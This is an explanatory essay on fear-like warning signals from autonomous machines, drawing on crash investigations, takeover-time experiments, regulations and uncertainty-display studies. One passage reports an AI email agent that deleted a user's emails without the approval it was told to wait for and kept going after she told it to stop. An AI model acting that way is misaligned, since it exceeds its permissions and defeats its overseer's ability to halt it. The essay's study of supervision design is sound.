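# Should autonomous machines signal something like fear to the humans supervising them?

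## What would it mean for a machine to signal fear?

An autonomous machine carries out a task without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and AI agents (language-model programs that act through email, files and other software). Most still have a supervisor, the person responsible for watching the machine and stepping in when needed. Supervision only works if that person learns in time that something is going wrong, so engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether such machines should produce a fear-like signal. This means any output that rises with the machine's own estimate of danger or doubt and serves to draw human attention, whether or not the machine feels anything.

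A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the gap that such a signal would fill. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system was heading along North Mill Avenue with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the road ahead of the car.

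The car's radar and laser sensors registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. According to the preliminary findings in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018), the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied. It did not determine that the car needed emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied instead on the operator, who looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

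The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The 4.7 seconds between the first detection and the decision that the car had to brake are more relevant to the design of supervision. The software kept changing its classification of the object, which is a fairly plain sign of trouble, and none of this reached the operator. "The system is not designed to alert the operator," the NTSB wrote in its preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) quoted. IEEE Spectrum's later *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* does describe an alert, but it came in the last second, while the software was holding back the brakes in case of a false alarm, and was too late to be useful to her.

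### Three functions of fear

Biologists tend to divide fear into stages. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) reviews work on rodents and proposes three units in the brain. A detection unit gathers sensory signs of a threat, an integration unit combines them and recruits the systems needed to respond, and an output unit starts the response. The response is a change of priorities. In an account that *The risks of unconcern* (2024) adopts from earlier neuroscience, some kinds of action take precedence, other activities stop, and attention narrows to whatever is relevant to the threat.

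Fear is also visible to other people, who act on it. In *The human fear paradox*, Grossmann (2023) argues that visible fear in infants draws care and protection from parents and others, and that this made fearfulness useful to a species that raises its young cooperatively. He points to a study in which two-and-a-half-year-old children avoided new objects and people more than chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans did. The evolutionary account is a hypothesis, but there is direct evidence that parents respond protectively when a child shows fear, and this is the part that matters for machines.

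Fear serves to detect danger, change behaviour and inform others. These functions occur together in a frightened child, but a designer can build one into a machine and leave out the rest. The Tempe car could detect danger, though haltingly, but had little of the other two functions. A delivery robot with its speed capped at walking pace moves cautiously everywhere without needing to measure danger. A fixed notice under every chatbot answer, warning of possible mistakes, only informs people. It does not count as a fear-like signal because it is the same whether the answer is a sum or a drug dose.

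None of these functions requires feeling. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) describes some of the human evidence. When experimenters showed people threatening images too briefly for conscious sight, the amygdala (a brain region central to defensive reactions) became active and the body responded, yet the participants reported no fear. Some patients with damage to the amygdala could still have emotional experiences. Bacteria move away from harmful molecules without any nervous system. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would keep the word "fear" for the conscious experience and call the rest "defensive survival circuits". Other researchers reject his further view that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce the experience, but the argument here depends only on the fact that detection and response can occur without the feeling. Informing others does not require feeling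 either, since a smoke detector can warn a whole household.

### A vehicle with a fear variable

Riaz and Niazi (2017), in *Validation of Enhanced Emotion Enabled Cognitive Agent*, went further than analogy and gave a simulated vehicle a quantity called fear. The design borrows from a psychological theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins, in which fear is a reaction to the prospect of an undesirable event. The program first estimates how likely a collision is, using 25 rules about distance and speed: if the gap is very short and the speed very high, for instance, the likelihood is very high. It combines this likelihood with the undesirability of the accident and a general intensity term to get a "fear potential". Then it subtracts a threshold:

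fear intensity = fear potential − fear threshold (when the potential exceeds the threshold)

The result goes to the motor-control module, which slows the vehicle. In one run, the vehicle began 2.9 feet behind the car in front, on the simulation's own scale, and its fear was 66 out of 100. It slowed, the gap grew to 4.38 feet, and fear fell to 49. Later the gap shrank below the distance the vehicle needed to stop, and fear rose to 76. Riaz and Niazi also ran the program on a prototype vehicle with sonar sensors, and fear again rose as an obstacle came closer.

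These tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The program computes fear from distance and speed, so a rise in fear as the gap closes mostly confirms that the code runs as written. Riaz and Niazi also report that their vehicle can stop in 277 feet at 50 mph, compared with 525 feet for a human driver. But they assigned the vehicle a reaction time of 0.44 seconds and the human driver 3.81 seconds. That difference accounts for the entire 248-foot advantage, so fear contributes nothing to it.

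The vehicle is still a clear example of an internal state with no display. Its fear variable changes how it drives, and a passenger would feel the car slow down and could guess why, but would not see the number. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Nonverbal Signaling Methods for Non-Humanoid Robots*, treat this as normal for robots. People constantly reveal information through posture and gaze, but most robots do not, so designers have to plan the signals that make a robot's internal state visible. Whether language models have comparable internal states is a newer and separate question.

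### Norman's case for machine fear

The best-known argument that machines need something like fear comes from the cognitive scientist and design theorist Donald Norman. *Why Machines Should Fear* (Gibbs, 2004), published in Scientific American, presents it as a claim that future machines would not be truly dependable without emotions. Norman gives his full argument in *Emotional Design* (2004).

The book divides the mind into a visceral level of fast automatic reactions, a behavioural level of practised routines, and a reflective level of conscious thought. Norman observes that machines already have crude versions of the visceral level. A fuse cuts the circuit when the current is too high. A backup power supply switches to battery when the mains fail, which gives a computer time to save its data and notify its human operators. In animals, the visceral level also alerts the higher levels,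 which look for the cause and work out a response, and Norman wants machines to do the same.

Norman's most useful example for supervision is a machine with backup parts, such as an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. When a component fails, a backup takes over and the machine seems to work normally, but its margin of safety has shrunk. Norman proposes that the failure should make the whole system "anxious", so that it triggers an alert and slows down or postpones non-urgent jobs until someone finds the cause. He also argues that a general state of caution covers cases nobody wrote a rule for. New problems arise faster than designers can anticipate them, and a machine that reasoned through everything that might go wrong could spend all day without acting.

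It is debatable how much of this depends on emotion. An engineer could accept the anxious backup system in full and call it a degraded operating mode with an alert. Norman offers analogies with animals but no experiment comparing machines with and without affect. Still, unlike a list of separate alarms, the analogy describes a single state that many kinds of trouble can trigger and that changes how the whole machine behaves. Norman is inconsistent about whether machines would feel anything. He writes of "real" emotions in machines, but a listener at a talk he gave that year took him to mean control systems that work as emotional systems do (Joho the Blog's *[etech] Don Norman keynote* (2004)).

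In *Emotional Design*, Norman also argues that a robot's expression should follow directly from its internal processing, so that people can see whether it is confident or confused. He objects to robots that select a happy or sad face and put it on. His example of a false display is HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which says it is afraid while an astronaut dismantles it but does nothing to save itself. The rule is good, but one of Norman's reasons for it, that people are very good at spotting fake emotion, is weak. A few pages later he describes a company vice president who typed questions to Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, mistook its replies for those of a rude colleague, and telephoned the colleague in a fury. People who are that easy to fool can't be relied on to detect a false display.

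### Four forms of signal

A machine's fear-like signal might be a gauge, a request for help, an alarm or an emotional display. These forms differ mostly in how much they interrupt the supervisor and how much explanation they provide.

A gauge shows a reading all the time. Riaz and Niazi's fear intensity would be a gauge if a dashboard showed it as a needle between 0 and 100. A gauge doesn't interrupt anyone, so it would have done little to help the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone.

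A request for help is more specific, since it names something the person can do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, so each suggestion was meant to be a request for a decision. Researchers call it escalation when an AI agent hands a choice to a human or a stronger reviewer instead of acting.

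Alarms interrupt people and often convey little beyond urgency. In a partly automated car, the typical alarm is the takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control, usually within seconds.

In *Emotional Autos*, Norman imagines a car that displays emotion by tensing up when its driver is about to change lanes. The seatbelts tighten, the seat straightens, and as the driver turns the wheel to the right, the car starts to quiver and buzz on that side. This is in effect a directional vibration warning, and a sensible one, because it shows where the danger is. Imitating body language is supposed to help the driver understand the warning quickly.

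The surroundings also limit which signals a robot can use. Cha and colleagues note that noise drowns out speech and that a talking robot disturbs people in a hospital or school, so lights, sounds and movement often work better.

### Calibration, compliance and reliance

A signal of any form is useful only if it tracks the real danger. The usual measure is calibration, the agreement between stated and actual reliability. Suppose a delivery robot estimates a 10% risk of failure on each of 200 trips. If about 20 trips fail, its estimates are well calibrated. If 60 fail, the robot understates the danger, and if 2 fail, it overstates it.

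A calibrated signal is useful only if it also separates dangerous trips from safer ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trips fail. A robot that shows a 5% risk on every trip is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor can't tell from the signal when to look. Another robot shows 1% on 900 trips, of which 9 fail, and 41% on the other 100, of which 41 fail. It is just as well calibrated, and its supervisor can see which 100 trips need the most attention.

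Suppose the second robot sounds an alarm on those 100 risky trips and stays silent on the rest. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it is silent. A supervisor who complies fully will intervene 100 times, 59 of them unnecessarily, and one who relies fully on the silence will miss 9 failures. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of those failures but also cause more unnecessary interventions. A supervisor can also be good at one habit and bad at the other. For example, one who answers every alarm promptly but never checks the machine in between will miss a failure that comes without an alarm.

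Human fear has the same difficulty. In a reply to Grossmann, Shteynberg (2023) argues that where help is plentiful, children's expressions of fear get more attention but become a less accurate guide to real threats. Groundless fear then wears out the adults who respond to it, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Shteynberg's claim is argued rather than measured, but it applies fairly well to machines. If a machine loses nothing by calling a human, but its maker loses a great deal when it misses a danger, the maker will set a low threshold for calling.

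### Five conditions for a useful signal

A fear-like signal can prevent harm only if the machine detects the danger, the person notices the signal, the person believes it, there is time to act, and the action is the right one. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time.

A machine can fail to detect danger even when its display works. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait for approval appears to have been lost when the agent compressed the mail to fit its working memory. The agent then began deleting emails. If the instruction was gone, the agent had no estimate of danger to show her, so a better warning light would not have helped.

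It is up to the person to notice the signal and believe it. The Tempe operator was looking elsewhere and would have missed a silent gauge. The driver in Norman's column feels the car quiver and replies, "Calm down, I know what I'm doing." The driver may be right, but people who have heard many false alarms also ignore true ones, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue.

At 43 mph a car covers about 63 feet a second, and braking from that speed requires about 178 feet by the stopping-distance formula that Riaz and Niazi take from highway engineering. Six seconds before impact the Tempe car was roughly 380 feet from Herzberg, so a warning at that moment would have left the operator about three seconds to look up, understand and brake. At 1.3 seconds the distance was about 80 feet. The formula assumes fairly gentle braking, and a hard stop takes less road, but 80 feet still leaves almost no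 time for a person to react. A warning given only once the danger is certain can therefore come too late to help, though warning at the first sign of doubt will produce more false alarms.

The last condition is that the supervisor must be able to act. Yue saw the deletions and understood them at once, but when she told the agent to stop, it kept going. SmarterArticles reports that nothing she sent from her phone had any effect and that she had to run to the computer the agent was working on.

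## How much warning do people need before taking over from a machine?

A machine that compensates well for a growing fault can use up the time its supervisor needs to take over. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that many accidents people blame on too much automation are failures of feedback. The equipment works well in ordinary conditions but gives the crew little information about what it is doing. When it reaches its limit, a crew that has had no part in the work must suddenly take over.

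### An autopilot that hid the problem

Norman's main example is China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people on board. After a routine throttle change the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it lost power altogether. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot had no control over the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, up to a limit of about 23 degrees. The flight data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how it used up that margin:

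| Seconds after the engine lost power | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 28 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 61 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 76 | 22.9° left | level |
| 111 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 128 | 20° left | 64° right |

For the first minute the bank angle, which pilots watch, hardly changed, while the control wheel turned to three times its earlier angle. Then the autopilot could correct no further, and the aircraft went from level to a 64-degree bank in 52 seconds. The captain disconnected the autopilot at that point, but only to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The aircraft rolled over and dived, and he did not regain control until about 9,500 feet. He landed at San Francisco with two people seriously injured and parts of the tail missing.

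Norman writes that the crew did not have enough time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit, but according to the NTSB, they knew that the engine had failed and had more than three minutes to deal with it. They missed the growing imbalance because the captain was watching the airspeed and neither had his hands on the wheel nor regularly checked it. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and noted that he had been trained to disconnect the autopilot when an engine failed. But it also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

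These explanations are compatible. A more disciplined captain would have avoided the dive, and a simple message might have let this captain avoid it too. If the autopilot had reported that it was holding the wheel 20 degrees to the left, the message would have come about half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

### Why a co-pilot might have spoken up

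Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would feel the aircraft pulling to one side and would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The first officer could say this without knowing the cause. The captain would learn only that level flight is taking unusual effort, which is reason enough to investigate.

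Norman supports this with a report an airline captain filed with NASA in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer noticed that the fuel level was falling in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding any engine. He reported it, although he didn't know the cause. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. A massive leak had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for it.

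Human partners can be just as uninformative. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, during the approach. The first officer made his callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence did not alarm him. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman uses the crash and the study to argue that poor communication is dangerous with or without automation. Both also slightly weaken his thought experiment, which assumes a talkative first officer and a captain who listens. The first officer on Flight 006 did warn the captain about the bank, but he had been busy with the radio and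 noticed it only at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

The autopilot moved the pilots' own control wheel, so the crew could have seen how hard the autopilot was working, but nobody looked. Like any gauge, the wheel did not interrupt anyone. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer again missed the wheel's movement, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

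Norman thinks designers leave out this kind of feedback mainly because the automation does not need it, so their task seems complete once the device does its job. A competent programmer could easily add a message for a known case, such as an autopilot that is using most of its available control. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would detect any unusual trend, including ones its designers had not thought of, and report it without becoming a nuisance.

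### Bainbridge's irony

Automation also makes people worse at taking over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes this in industrial control rooms, where operators watch an automatic process and step in when it goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again, overshooting and correcting to bring the process to a new level when a few smooth actions were once enough. Yet a takeover usually demands more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. The most reliable machines give people the least practice, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

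The operator also loses track of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Telling people to keep watching doesn't solve this, because even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Her paper argues from earlier research and industrial practice, and its figures don't transfer directly to the road. But a driver who looks up from a film has to build the same kind of mental picture, and the scene changes much faster. In a later essay about cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work.

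### From alert to action

Engineers divide automated driving into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may do something else, and the car issues a takeover request when the driver must take over again. The time budget is the time from that request until the car reaches the hazard.

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the takeover request sounds. She has to notice the sound, recognise what it means and look up. Then she has to work out what is blocking the lane, how fast she is approaching it, and whether another car is beside her or coming up from behind. Only then can she decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act.

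Her hands can return to the wheel well before she understands any of this. She can reach for the wheel in response to a sound without knowing anything about the traffic, but understanding it takes several glances, including one over the shoulder. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel could therefore give control to someone who doesn't yet know where to steer. The captain of Flight 006 is an extreme case. He meant to level the wings, but ten seconds after he disconnected the autopilot, the flight recorder showed the control wheel turned 59 degrees to the right, in the direction of the roll. The NTSB concluded that he was disoriented. He and the first officer thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the instruments were almost certainly working.

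### How long drivers take

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared five and seven seconds of warning in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while working on a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them the automated system was flawless and they need not watch the road unless it signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane, and at the same moment a tone sounded and an icon lit up. The middle lane was free, so drivers could steer round the crash or stop. A comparison group drove the same route by hand, without the tone.

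With five seconds of warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. They used more than half of the extra two seconds before acting, which seems sensible because it gave them longer to look and decide. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if a car had been in the blind spot.

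Drivers taking over from automation also manoeuvred more harshly than people driving by hand. Their peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds' warning and 5.67 m/s² with seven. Manual drivers averaged 2.89 and 1.78 m/s² when the crash came into view at the same distances. Even with seven seconds' warning, drivers returning from automation manoeuvred about twice as harshly as manual drivers who had five.

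The groups were small, with 28 usable participants in the automated condition, and the difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second budgets was not statistically significant. The experiment gives good reason to think that seven seconds is tight for a distracted driver, but it can't establish how many seconds would be enough.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. In the slowest experiment, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took control after about 20 seconds.

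Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which helps to isolate the effect of each factor:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
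| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of the time budget is better supported but easy to misread. People take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check their mirrors and adjust their position first. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, discusses earlier work in which drivers took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control when they were not under time pressure. A very fast takeover may therefore be a sign of an emergency, and the shortest possible takeover time is the wrong goal for a designer.

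Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, and this effect of practice fits Bainbridge's argument. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the published average times are probably too short for a driver who has not had to take over in months.

Average times are a poor basis for a safety limit because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Reported averages also leave out people who never responded, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators. For these reasons, the meta-analysis does not recommend a safe time budget. Two earlier reviews that it cites suggested figures. One described less than seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other described ten seconds as adequate. Ten seconds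 may be a reasonable starting point for someone who is awake and reading, but it would be a poor assumption for someone who has fallen asleep.

### Seconds and metres

At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds, 233 metres in seven and 333 metres in ten. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The car can give that much warning only if it recognises the problem from that far away, so the range of its sensors limits the time budget, however good the alert is.

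Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds of warning reacted after 2.06 seconds on average. A driver who brakes at that point has covered 69 metres and must brake at about 5.7 m/s² to stop in the remaining 98 metres. With seven seconds of warning, the average reaction time was 3.10 seconds, which leaves 130 metres and requires braking at only 4.3 m/s².

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. By that standard, even an average driver who gets five seconds' warning and stays in his lane is already in an emergency when he presses the brake. A driver who reacts more slowly has to brake even harder or swerve.

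### What the rules require

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h for these systems, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

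The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must make one before planned events, such as its motorway exit, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. It must also control equipment such as the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can see well enough to take over at any time. As soon as the demand begins, the car must suspend whatever the driver is doing on its built-in screens, but it cannot switch off the driver's own phone. This is a significant gap because handheld devices add more than a second to the average takeover.

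If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. If a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Bainbridge recommended much the same thing in 1983. She thought manual control could be acceptable if operators had several minutes to work out what was happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Cars have an advantage over aircraft because they can stop, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard.

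On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if regulators have already approved them under the new rules. China, which helped write the global regulation, is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and the more autonomous Level 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says that these will include stronger requirements for training and informing users. Training will still matter at Level 3, where the car can prompt a distracted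 driver to take over.

### What a last-moment request cannot do

Making a takeover request louder mainly helps people notice it. Drivers take over much faster with sound or vibration than with an icon alone, but Zhang and colleagues found little further benefit from changing the type of alert. Requests that indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten takeover times, though they might improve the driver's choice of action. A louder tone does not help a driver judge whether the next lane is clear, or increase the distance between the car and the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers concentrate on preparing drivers and on detecting hazards from further away.

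The Tempe crash suggests how little warning is too little. In the BMW simulator, the manual drivers with five seconds to spare took an average of 1.23 seconds to respond once the simulated crash came into view, excluding one who had acted before it was visible. That average comes from only four people in a different situation, but they were awake, driving and already looking at the road. In Tempe, Uber's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car had to brake. If an alarm had sounded at that moment, someone who responded as fast as the simulator drivers would have begun to brake or steer less than a tenth of a second before the collision.

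An earlier warning would have to rest on weaker signs, such as the angle of the control wheel on Flight 006 or fading lane markings on a motorway. A takeover request for every such sign would constantly interrupt the driver, and a person supervising several machines could get many requests at once. A quieter, fear-like signal might get the driver to look up before they need to act. Researchers have tested uncertainty displays based on this idea in simulators. If the first clear evidence of danger comes only a second or two before impact, the car has to brake by itself.

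## Does a running display of the machine's uncertainty help?

A car that shows its uncertainty all the time gives the driver a chance to look up before the alert to take over. In simulators, drivers with such a display usually take over more safely than those without one. But watching the display takes effort, and people absorbed in something else can be slow to notice a change.

### A car with a heartbeat

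The closest test of a fear-like gauge is an experiment at Loughborough University in which a simulated car displayed a pulse. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested 34 drivers in a mock-up of a Land Rover cockpit. The car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, through intermittent fog, while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. For one group, the instrument cluster showed a stylised heartbeat and a number. The pulse was 50 beats per minute when visibility was above a kilometre, and it rose to 140 as visibility fell to about 91 metres. Whenever the pulse went up, the screen flashed red for half a second.

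The researchers chose a pulse because human heart rates rise under stress, and because people struggle to distinguish the small differences in facial expression that would be needed to show several levels of uncertainty. They chose fog because its droplets scatter laser sensors' beams. But they tied the pulse directly to visibility, so the experiment did not test whether a real car can estimate its own uncertainty.

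Towards the end of the drive, the fog was thickest and the pulse stayed at 140 for 40 seconds. Then the car issued its only takeover request, seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so a driver who swerved without looking risked a different collision.

| Average after the takeover request | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
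| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Time to collision is the time left before a crash if both vehicles keep their current speeds, so its minimum shows how close a driver came to crashing. Drivers with the heartbeat kept a safer margin and steered less violently. They did not react significantly faster, and their advantage seems to come from what they did before the request. In the 40 seconds before it, they shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other group's viewing did not change significantly. The heartbeat group also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation and blanked the screens halfway through the drive.

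Knowing about the fog may have mattered a great deal. At 70 mph, a car seven seconds from a collision is about 219 metres away. If the simulated fog hid objects as real fog does, the drivers could not see the stopped vehicle when the request came, and a driver who kept going at full speed would have seen it only about three seconds before impact.

The researchers also asked drivers at intervals to rate their trust in the car as a percentage. In the heartbeat group, trust fell as the fog thickened. In the other group, it did not vary with visibility, even though drivers could see the fog if they looked up. Kunze and colleagues call this better calibration of trust. One failure is too few to test calibration, but the ratings show that the display helped drivers tell riskier conditions from safer ones.

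Drivers who had the display reported more effort and completed less of the search task, even when the pulse was at its lowest. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their viewing time on the display. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes.

The racing pulse on the dashboard did not appear to make drivers nervous, as their own heart rates and frustration ratings did not differ between the groups. Heart rate may have been too blunt a measure to reveal mild unease, though, since even the emergency request raised it by only about one beat per minute. Because the comparison group had no uncertainty display at all, the experiment can't show whether a heartbeat works better than a plain number.

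### An uncertain face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had earlier tested a symbol that appeared only when the automation was uncertain, showing a face with an uncertain expression and a hand gesture. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also better understood that the system was fallible, and they trusted and accepted the car more.

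In another 2013 simulator experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars that filled as the car's confidence rose. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster. This is close to the ideal result for a display, because drivers could relax while the car was driving well and still be ready to take over when needed.

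The bars lowered trust, however, while the face raised it. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. This can't be the whole explanation, since the face gave no reason either. The face may also have implied that all was well whenever it was absent, because it appeared only in unclear situations, whereas the bars constantly reminded people that the car's confidence varies. Both displays seem to have improved takeovers, so a change in trust is a poor measure of whether a display works.

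### Getting the driver to notice

Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), compared the heartbeat with a display that people could notice without looking at it directly. A strip of light above the tablet became more conspicuous as uncertainty rose, and at the highest level the seat also vibrated. Twenty-four drivers tried both versions.

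When uncertainty rose from its lowest level, drivers using the heartbeat took an average of 7.8 seconds to look at the road, compared with 2.6 seconds using the light strip. The heartbeat average is longer than the seven seconds of warning that the takeover request gave. At the highest level, drivers looked at the road 45% of the time with the light and vibration, compared with 32% with the heartbeat. With the light and vibration, they also took over better and reported less workload. Some of this advantage probably arose because the light was next to the tablet they were already looking at.

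Sound can serve a similar purpose. In *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) tested 60 drivers who answered trivia questions while a simulated car drove itself. The basic display showed a green road symbol. When the car needed help, the symbol changed to a red steering wheel and an audible warning sounded. Two other groups also had a confidence bar that turned yellow five seconds before the request for help, and one of these groups heard a chime as the bar changed.

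Drivers with the bar looked up sooner after the takeover request, but only those with the chime took over significantly faster than the basic group. Gaspar and colleagues describe this as an advantage of continuous feedback over discrete feedback. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bar had only three levels and gave its users a five-second head start. A basic display that issued its takeover request five seconds earlier might have done as well.

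The same experiment included two failures that the car did not detect, in which it drifted out of its lane while the display still showed full confidence. Only one of the 60 drivers responded in time to both failures. In 63 of the 120 cases, the driver looked up only after the car had jerked itself back into the lane. Yet when drivers were asked how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, their average answer was near the middle of the scale. A confidence display can't help when the machine doesn't detect its own failure, and a full green bar may even discourage people from checking.

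In the largest of these experiments, an uncertainty display alone did not get people to watch the road more. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries that seemed to float in front of the windscreen during a simulated drive of about 14 minutes. The uncertainty score came from 18 experts, who had rated a film of the route moment by moment. One group saw the uncertainty as bars beside the video that grew and changed from green through yellow to red. For a second group, when uncertainty was high, the picture disappeared but the sound continued, and a message told them to check the environment. A third group had both, and the rest just watched the video.

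| Group | Time looking at the video area, whole drive | The same, excluding high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The difference in viewing time between the group with bars and the group with plain video is small enough to be chance. But the group with bars looked at the video significantly longer than either group with interruptions. Near the end of the drive, a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, and the group with bars was late to look. Gerber and colleagues judged their lateness by watching maps of where people looked, so this finding is weaker evidence than the viewing times.

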